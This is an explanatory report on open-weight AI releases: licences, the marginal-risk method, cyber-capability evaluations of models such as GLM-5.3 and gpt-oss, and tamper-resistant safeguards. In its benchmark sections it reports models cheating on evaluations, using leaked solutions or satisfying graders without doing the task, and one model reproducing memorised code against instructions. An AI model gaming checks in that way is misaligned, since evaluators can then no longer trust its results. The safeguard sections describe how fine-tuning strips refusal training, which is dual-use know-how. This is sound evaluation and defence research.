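A licence sets out what people may do with the files. Without one, users are unsure of their rights. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had no licence.

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, change and sell a model as long as they keep the licence notice. Apache 2.0 also grants rights to the contributors' patents. In his lecture, Lambert lists DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 under MIT, and Qwen, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss under Apache 2.0.

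Both licences were meant for software. White and colleagues argue that weights are data, and that most permissive licences leave unclear whether people may modify and redistribute data. A developer might exploit this gap to demand royalties once many businesses depend on its model, though no court has settled the question. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence, from 2025, is meant to close the gap with permissive terms that cover weights, data and code together.

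Several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have custom licences:

| Model | Who needs the developer's permission | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million in 12 months | Show the name "Kimi K3" in products with over 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Muse Spark Open | Hosting businesses above $20 million | "Built with Muse" label; list of banned uses |
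| GLM-5.3 | Hosting businesses with revenue above $10 billion in 12 months, which must pass a Z.ai security review | Keep the licence notice |
| MiniMax M3 | Companies whose products earn more than $20 million a year | Credit and notify MiniMax; list of banned uses |

A cloud company with $50 million in annual revenue that wants to offer all four models to its customers would need agreements with Moonshot and Meta but not with Z.ai. Whether it would need one with MiniMax depends on how much the product earns.

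Moonshot's threshold, which the newsletter Interconnected called "comically low", applies to almost every company that resells access to models. The clause lets Moonshot earn money when other companies host the model, while individuals and most businesses use it for free. Z.ai's threshold is 500 times as high, so for nearly everyone the GLM-5.3 licence works like the MIT licence. Z.ai's licence also avoids the problem that White and colleagues describe, because it defines "Software" to include the weights.

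Licence terms can change from one version of a model to the next. MiniMax used Apache 2.0 for its M1 model, according to systems-analysis.ru. For M2.7, MiniMax (2026) required written permission for commercial use. M3 allows commercial use again. Users on Hugging Face thanked the company for the improvement, but one complained that the definition of commercial use was still ambiguous. A business should read the licence for the exact version it plans to use.

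Z.ai moved from the MIT licence to its own terms with GLM-5.3, but people can still use and share GLM-5.2 under its permissive licence, as they can with old versions of Megatron Core.

### What a licence can enforce

Licences work best against companies that have a public name, customers and money. A large cloud provider can't secretly sell access to Kimi K3, and it would rather sign an agreement than risk a lawsuit. A model's developer can also ask websites to remove copies that break its licence.

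Restrictions are harder to enforce on private use. As Solaiman points out, a developer can't see how people use a downloaded model, and going to court takes time and money. A list of banned uses won't stop a criminal who runs the model on rented machines under a false name. Z.ai's security review won't either, because it applies only to the very largest hosts.

Even ordinary users ignore some conditions. Lambert says that people have largely not followed requirements to display a model's name, and that much of the language in custom licences is untested in court. White and colleagues found people publishing fine-tuned versions of restricted models under Apache 2.0, although they had no right to change the licence. Someone who downloads such a version may not know about the original terms.

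It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them. If it doesn't, a developer might have a claim only against people who agreed to its terms, not against someone who got a copy elsewhere. Licences can therefore help a developer earn money from a model, but they are a poor way to prevent misuse.

### A decision about a strong coding model

Suppose a laboratory has trained a coding model that finds and exploits software flaws better than any open-weight model, but not as well as the best closed ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was in roughly this position in August 2026. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can write working attacks, it solved 105 of 869 tasks within the shorter time limit, while Kimi K3 solved 36. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216, although noze notes that Z.ai did not measure that result itself.

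The laboratory is considering three plans.

| Plan | What it gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | Quick adoption; outside research; a tool for defenders who can't send their code to another company | Monitoring; the power to withdraw or repair the model; any head start for defenders; much of the hosting revenue |
| Give security teams three months, then publish | Time to fix flaws; records of how people use the model; a chance to change the plan | Three months of wider adoption and research; possibly its lead over rivals; control, once it publishes |
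| Offer hosted access only | Lasting control over access; monitoring; hosting revenue | Customers who want their own copy; most research on the model's insides; help from outside developers |

**Publishing now** would reach a large market. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of traffic on a service run by the software company Vercel rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. But attackers would get the model on the same day as the people who have to fix the flaws it finds.

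**A head start** for security teams before the weights are released helps most in its first months. Suppose the teams use the model to find 1,000 serious flaws at once, and programmers fix half of the remaining flaws each month. About 780 would be left after 11 days, the time Z.ai waited, and 125 after three months. A fourth month would remove only about 60 more. In practice, repairs are less regular and many users are slow to install them, so some systems would still be vulnerable when the weights came out.

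The laboratory should give security teams hosted access during this period, because a single leak of the weights would end the head start. Teams that can't send confidential code to an outside service would have to wait or work on the laboratory's secured machines.

The laboratory may not get the full three months. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on average, and this model is already behind the best closed ones. Rivals also race to publish. Lambert (2026) describes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* how the American start-up Reflection and the French company Mistral announced new models in October 2026, but Meta released the weights of a stronger one before either had published theirs. If another developer publishes an equally capable model, waiting no longer keeps that ability from attackers.

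**Hosted-only access** gives the most control, but it can also shut out defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. After an attack on its systems, Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 because government restrictions kept it from using Anthropic's newest Claude models, The Stack reported. Hosting also doesn't stop all misuse, since attackers can disguise their requests or use stolen accounts.

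The three-month head start is the best of the three plans for this laboratory if risk tests find nothing worse than the model's known hacking ability. The laboratory should publish sooner if a rival releases an equally capable model. It should keep the model hosted if the tests or the usage records reveal a danger it can't fix.

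## Testing a model before its weights are published

A developer that offers a hosted model can test it together with the account checks, filters and monitoring around it. Before publishing the weights, a developer has to test the model without those protections, because other people can take them away. If the model refuses a dangerous request during testing, that shows how it behaves as released, but it is weak evidence of how an altered copy will behave. People who have the weights can remove the safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains.

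The tester also has to allow for later improvements. Other people may write better software around the published weights, such as programs that let a model run code, search the web or check its own work over many hours. Further training can also add abilities. Z.ai said it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze. Japan's AI Safety Institute then found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A test of GLM-5.2 as Z.ai delivered it in June would have missed most of that potential. Because Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights, another group with enough skill and computing power could have tried similar training.

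A realistic test gives the model good tools, trains it for the dangerous task, and measures what it can do once it no longer refuses. The developer should leave some margin in the results because tools may improve after release. Some developers try to build safeguards that resist retraining, but a tester can't assume these will hold.

### The marginal-risk method

A model may be able to help with something dangerous without making it any easier, because people may already have other ways to do it. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for estimating it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its six steps, which come down to these tasks:

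1. Specify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and against whom.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people could do without open models.
3. List the existing defences and judge how well they work.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk of releasing the weights.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

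Kapoor and colleagues used the method to review earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. They concluded that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk. Findings often conflicted because the studies covered different steps and relied on different assumptions. For example, researchers who show that a chatbot can explain a dangerous procedure, but don't check whether a search engine gives the same explanation, have skipped the second step.

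### The method applied to a known software flaw

For example, a laboratory might want to publish a strong coding model but fear that criminals will use it to attack companies through a flaw in common office software. The software's maker has already published a fix, but many companies have not installed it. A criminal who knows about the flaw still needs a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in.

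**The existing risk** depends on how fast criminals can already write code that exploits a software flaw. Suppose a competent group needs five days with its current tools, which include older open-weight models. **The existing defences** are updates, backups and monitoring of company networks. If half of the companies that still have the flaw install the fix each week, then 0.5^(5/7), or 61 per cent, of those exposed at the start are still exposed after five days.

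The release adds risk by making exploits faster to develop. If the new model cuts the work to one day, 91 per cent of companies are still exposed when the exploit is ready, compared with 61 per cent without the model. The release therefore adds 30 percentage points. It may also let less skilled groups carry out attacks, which the laboratory would have to estimate separately.

**New defences** could make up for the faster attacks. If companies updated more quickly, so that half of those still without the fix installed it each day, 50 per cent would be exposed after one day, which is fewer than before the release.

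| Situation | Days until the exploit works | Companies still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 5 | 61% |
| After the release | 1 | 91% |
| After the release, with faster updates | 1 | 50% |

This estimate is very uncertain. An exposed company won't necessarily become a victim, since criminals have to choose it and get past its other defences. Small companies may also be unable to update daily. The five-day figure is the most important assumption. If criminals already had a tool that did the work in one day, publishing this model would add almost no risk by this route. The laboratory should therefore spend much of its testing effort on existing tools, as well as on its own model.

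### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a well-funded attacker by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as an agent that wrote and ran code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

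OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that the tests had to answer about the larger model:

- Could an attacker fine-tune it to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity? High is a level in OpenAI's own safety rules. In biology, it roughly means that a model could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.
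- Would the release significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology?

Even after the extra training, gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the work and agreed with the finding.

To answer the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other developers' open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. On most biology tests, at least one of these models already matched gpt-oss or came close. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. They say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

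OpenAI had some of the best training software and staff in the world, so if its own team couldn't make gpt-oss reach High, most attackers in 2025 probably couldn't either. The result is weaker evidence of what attackers can do with the same weights later. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below High also depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High, so a mistake about o3 would carry over to gpt-oss.

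#### Which models have overtaken the comparison

Open-weight models passed the level of o3, released in April 2025, within about a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated GLM-5.2 in July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI then found Moonshot's Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 in August.

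The 2025 comparison is therefore out of date for hacking. A developer that fine-tuned a new model today and found it no better at hacking than o3 could reasonably say that publishing it would help hackers little, since they can already download a better one. A developer with a model as strong as GLM-5.3 can't rely on OpenAI's result and needs to run its own worst-case test. Biology is less clear, because CAISI's comparisons cover general ability and hacking, not biology.

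### Two assessments of GLM-5.3

Two American organisations published assessments of GLM-5.3 in September 2026 that seem at first to disagree. On 17 September, CAISI reported that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but clearly weaker than the best American models. On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits on its own, much like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release and had given only to selected defenders.

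Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about running models at home, sets out the figures from both.

| | Anthropic | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Claude Mythos Preview | The best American models |
| ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 | 61.1%, against 100% |
| Second benchmark | 4% of tasks, against 6% (Binary Exploitation) | 9.4%, against 44.4% (ExploitGym) |
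| How they counted | Complete exploits in each attempt | Best of three attempts, with credit for partial success |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can build an exploit for a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It has 41 tasks, so 410 attempts would be ten per task. Anthropic's second benchmark has 100 tasks based on open-source programs, and an attempt succeeds only if the model takes full control of what the program does next. Anthropic ran all the tests in isolated systems, against targets that existed only for the test.

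GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2 per cent of its ExploitBench attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7 per cent. The difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95 per cent margin of error would be about 4.6 points even if all the attempts were independent, and ten attempts at the same task are not fully independent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of the 100 tasks on the second benchmark. Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, although GLM-5.3's score of 4 per cent is only about four tasks.

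Much of the gap between 12 and 61 per cent comes from how each organisation counted results. If every attempt had an independent 12.2 per cent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 1 − 0.878³ = 32 per cent of the time. Partial credit widens the gap further. For example, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, but CAISI found that it never got as far as running its own code on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average.

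The two findings are also more compatible than they seem, because a model can match the best models of April and still be well behind the best of September. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

#### Cost, safeguards and defenders

Anthropic's researchers also tested the models in longer sessions. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a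 person's time, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

That price is for a session that worked. If only one session in eight succeeded, roughly GLM-5.3's rate on ExploitBench, each success would cost about $163 on average. This is still cheap, but the researchers were experts who knew what to ask for and could judge the result. Someone without their training would probably need more attempts.

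GLM-5.3's safeguards often failed in Anthropic's simulated tests, while those on Claude held.

Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems. The selected users of Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, its tests found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the vulnerabilities had existed for about 40 years.

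### What developers published before release

Developers differ widely in how much they tell the public about these risks before they publish weights, and the amount a single developer discloses can change within a few months.

| Developer and model | Evidence available by the time of release | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Worst-case fine-tuning in biology and cybersecurity; comparison with o3 and other open models | OpenAI judged its own model |
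| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | Trials with people in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological planning | Small groups; no worst-case fine-tuning in the trials |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | No hacking benchmarks from Z.ai | Hacking ability |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Scores on three hacking benchmarks; field tests with partners | How dangerous an altered copy could be |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | A test by the American and British governments' institutes | Effect of further training |
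| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Training recipe, much of the data and scores for general skills | Apparently no worst-case test |

**Meta** tested Llama 3.1 in 2024 by asking 62 of its employees to attempt hacking challenges, first with only the internet and then with the model as well, according to its report on the Llama 3 models. In a second trial, pairs of people spent six hours planning an imaginary chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some with only the internet. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either trial. Such trials measure marginal risk more directly than a benchmark does, because they compare results with the model to results with only the internet. But 62 people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and Meta's employees may not resemble likely attackers. For Muse Spark Open in 2026, Meta gave the open version extra safety training, but outsiders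 can't tell from this what the model could do if someone removed that training.

Z.ai published no hacking benchmarks for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Two months later, it published GLM-5.3's scores on CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym before releasing the weights. It had also tested the model with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security companies including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. One observer they quote saw this as a sign that Chinese developers of open-weight models were becoming more sophisticated about risk. However, the screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service.

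Moonshot is the only one of these developers whose model went through a joint government test before its weights were due to be published. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3 while it was available only as a service. Outsiders usually test too late to influence the decision to publish the weights. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 three weeks after the release. Its report on GLM-5.3 came 23 days after the weights were published, and Anthropic's came after 35 days. By then, a warning could help defenders prepare, but Z.ai could no longer withdraw the weights.

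NVIDIA published much of Nemotron 3's training text, so outsiders can search it for dangerous material. The model's technical reports focus on skills and speed, and do not appear to include a test in which someone tries to make the model dangerous. Good training documentation makes it easier for others to run such a test but doesn't replace it.

OpenAI's study remains the best example for other developers to follow, because it tested an altered version of the model. They should also borrow from Moonshot's case by letting an outside institute test the model before the weights are released. Small developers may not be able to afford a full worst-case study, but they could fine-tune the model on a few hundred relevant tasks and report how much its scores rise.

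### The choice of baseline

A developer can make a release look safe or dangerous by choosing what to compare it with. GLM-5.3 looks like a major change beside GLM-5.2, which built no complete exploits on Anthropic's second benchmark, but a small one beside the closed models of September 2026. Both comparisons are valid, because people who can't get access to the best closed models gain a great deal from GLM-5.3, while those who already have access gain little.

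The fairest baseline is what the likely attacker can actually use. Closed models count only partly toward it, because their developers monitor and restrict their use. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may therefore have different baselines, in which case releasing the weights would help them by different amounts.

The baseline also changes as other developers release models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If another developer will soon publish an equally capable model, releasing this one mainly changes when attackers get that capability.

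Comparing each model with the best open one can also let risk build up gradually. Suppose every developer publishes only if its model is at most 10 per cent more dangerous than the last. After eight releases, the newest model could be 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, times as dangerous as the original, even though no developer made a large change. A fixed limit prevents this. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against a fixed limit, its High level, and also compared it with other open models, a standard that shifts as new models are released. A developer whose model passes the comparison but exceeds the fixed limit should withhold the weights until it has evidence that defences have kept up.

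### Evaluators with something to sell

Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai. Vonk points out that GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival and that Anthropic ended its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. He adds that Anthropic's concern may be both real and convenient. Z.ai has the opposite interest. When it launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few companies controlling them. OpenAI had an interest in finding its own gpt-oss safe enough to release. CAISI is part of the American government, which competes with China over AI.

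Readers can still learn from evaluators with a stake in the results where those evaluators agree. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor, and CAISI measured 61.1 per cent. Neither Z.ai's wish to sell the model nor the American government's rivalry with China explains why both found such a large improvement. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 separately and got its best result so far from an open-weight model. Japan's institute also found a large increase in ability. Together, these results are strong evidence that GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than earlier open models.

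The conclusions drawn from this are harder to check. Anthropic wrote that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards but, as Vonk notes, did not mention the two weeks Z.ai had set aside to strengthen them. Whether a safeguard is "meaningful" depends partly on whether the evaluator thinks anyone should publish such weights. An evaluator that competes with the developer should publish its scoring rules and as many individual results as it safely can, and let a government institute repeat the main test.

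### From a benchmark to an attack

A high benchmark score can exaggerate how dangerous a model is. In CyberGym, a model receives a description of a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, slightly above the 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. But breaking into a program takes much more than making it crash. noze notes that 759 crashes in the CyberGym research led to only nine confirmed zero-days, flaws that the software's maker did not yet know about. GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym would also have been a poor guide to how it compared with the best American models on ExploitBench, which requires much more of the work of an attack.

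Irregular's test came closer to a real attack. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based partly on real incidents. GLM-5.3 had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. It completed three of the scenarios at least once. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting a scenario as completed after a single success is fair when an attacker can try many companies, but too generous when the attacker gets only one chance before a company notices.

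A model may also do well on a test because the answers were in its training data. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code helped the model in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, because the model could compare the altered program with the original. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, and the model repeatedly wrote out memorised code even when Irregular told it not to. Memorisation would be less useful for finding flaws in a company's private software, which the model wasn't trained on.

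Models can cheat in other ways too. CAISI searched the records of its tests and found cases in which a model had obtained a leaked solution or had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task. Z.ai tried to prevent cheating in at least one of its benchmarks by letting the model reach only a short list of websites, according to its model card. Reading the records of successful runs takes much longer than counting them, but a tester who doesn't read them may mistake a remembered solution or a shortcut for hacking skill.

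Benchmarks can also make a model look safer than it is. Most of them test one model at a time, so a developer can miss what an attacker could do by combining its model with others. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports on tests in which models tried to break into practice websites. DeepSeek V4 Pro alone was not much better than earlier open-weight models, but the combination of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 was.

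The security researcher Joshua Saxe raises a related problem. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds most criminal groups back. They could gain more from a private model that gives them moderate help with all their work, from breaking into a network to extending their access inside it. If he is right, a test of exploit building alone measures the most impressive ability rather than the most useful one. His argument is a forecast, though. By 6 October, Lambert had found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*

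These errors don't cancel out exactly. A laboratory can reduce them by using private test programs that no model has seen, letting the model work with the best open models, and including at least one long exercise against a network with active defenders. It should also report how much human help each success needed, because an ability that requires an expert's guidance mostly helps people who are already dangerous, while one that works for a beginner adds new attackers.

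## Building safeguards that last after release

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can also add filters and account checks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training comes with downloaded weights. A developer can publish its filters too, but users don't have to run them, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

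Refusal training is also easy to undo, because it teaches a model when to withhold an answer but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied with harmful requests after tampering. Every model scored above 0.74 under the worst attack while keeping at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a company can damage this safeguard by accident.

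Larger models were no safer. In a smaller set of tests, the same attack brought Qwen3 32B to 0.86 (versus 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version) and Llama 3 70B to 0.93 (versus 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter version).

Researchers have therefore looked for protection that stays in the weights. One approach keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, and another makes the finished weights hard to retrain.

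### Removing dangerous material from the training text

If a model never learned a subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject instead of just removing a refusal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the text for some of them. The filter had two stages:

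1. A program searched each document for terms that a language model had collected from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed at once.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged relevant to biological threats.

The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100s, and the classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search caught. These made up more than 8 per cent of the total and inevitably included harmless biology.

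The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about biological threats, but about as well on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They resisted hostile fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

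The attacks still need little computing power. They took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost about $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The public dataset and tests they used, which cover related but fairly harmless knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make.

#### What filtering can't prevent

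A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen topics, prevented this. But none of the protected models withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. The model may add little in such cases, though, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model.

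Filtering is also better at keeping facts out of a model than at preventing behaviour. Removing toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from producing it, perhaps because insults need no specialist knowledge. Results depend on how a developer filters, and Casper and colleagues point out that filtering did not work well when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss.

Hacking is especially hard to safeguard against because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model can also learn to hack through practice, which filtering its pretraining text would not prevent. Axios reported that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments.

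#### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Removing words and phrases slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but not of other subjects.

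The filtered model could still learn when to refuse. After the same refusal training, it declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model.

Removing whole documents gave less durable protection here than in *Deep Ignorance*. Restoring the 1.8-billion-parameter model's medical ability after document removal took only 1.5 times as many tokens as restoring it after unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose certain knowledge. With the finer filter, it took 13 times as many.

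*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that filtering alone was even easier to undo. Its largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, was trained without the 20% of the text that had the most medical content. After fine-tuning on just 100,000 tokens of medical text, it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

They then used some of the removed text as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, which is 20 times as many as with filtering alone but only about one ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining text. The advantage over filtering was threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with model size. The model did almost as well on general text but worse on biology questions.

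The gap between 100,000 tokens and the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* comes partly from how the teams measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer questions. The subjects and model sizes also differed. A developer therefore can't promise the same resistance for its own model based on the number of steps or tokens in one study.

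Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge the 2025 result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that two models can give identical answers yet learn at different speeds, so a lack of knowledge doesn't guarantee slow relearning. They tested this on the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the filtered model got 58.5 per cent of the attacker's training questions right and the unfiltered one 68.9 per cent. A change that took little compute and left the filtered model's initial answers the same raised its score to 69.3 per cent. The team also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, without removing any text.

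The filtered model's score on questions that were not part of the fine-tuning rose from 45 to 54 per cent after the change, still below the unfiltered model's 60. The test also covered far fewer than 10,000 steps. But the result makes it doubtful that missing knowledge explains all of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured.

The same problem arises in biological models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on the viral proteins that the filter had removed restored almost all of the lost ability, though larger models needed more computation.

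Another method trains the model on the dangerous material but steers what it learns from that material into separate parameters, which the developer deletes before release. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), undoing this took as many fine-tuning steps as undoing strict filtering.

### Where a filter fits into the training software

A developer has to filter the training text before or during pretraining. A company that starts from someone else's weights is too late to do this, because the model has already learned from the text.

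In NVIDIA's software, the natural place to filter dangerous topics out of training data is NeMo Curator, which prepares that data. NVIDIA's overview of its NeMo tools lists Curator only for general data preparation and mentions no such filter. It also lists Guardrails, a separate tool that controls a running model's responses, but a person who downloads the model can run it without Guardrails. The training frameworks generally accept whatever text the user supplies. No open framework appears to filter out material on biological weapons or similar subjects by default.

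A team can add such a filter itself. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models, though not the text they removed. Their method only changes which documents go into training, so it requires no change to Megatron or any other training framework.

The newer methods require changes to the training code. To filter individual tokens, the framework has to leave them out when it calculates the model's error. The method in *DETER* needs a second set of optimizer states for the steps that suppress medical knowledge. With the Adam optimizer, that would add 560 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, or 8 bytes per parameter on top of the usual 16.

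Default filters in popular tools would make this work easier for small teams. They would need regular maintenance. Developers would also need a way to turn them off, since a medical laboratory may have good reasons to train on virology. A poor filter is expensive to correct, because the developer may discover the problem only after pretraining and have to start again.

### Training the weights to resist change

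Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to protect a model after pretraining. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), repeatedly simulates an attack and adjusts the model to make the attack less successful:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. The software fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps on the restricted subject, as an attacker might.
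3. It measures how well the attack worked, then changes the original weights so that the same attack would work less well.
4. It also trains the original on ordinary text, to preserve its other abilities.

The software repeats steps 2 to 4 for 750 rounds. If θ stands for the weights, it tries to minimise

a × R(attack(θ)) + b × K(θ)

R is low when the attacked copy still lacks the targeted knowledge, and K is low when the original model keeps its general ability. The numbers a and b set the balance between these two goals. For dangerous knowledge, R is lowest when the copy is as uncertain as possible about the next token. When the team instead tried to maximize the copy's error, the model resisted only the first few steps of an attack.

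TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B against up to 26 kinds of attack, most lasting 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No safeguard | Earlier unlearning method (RMU), after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
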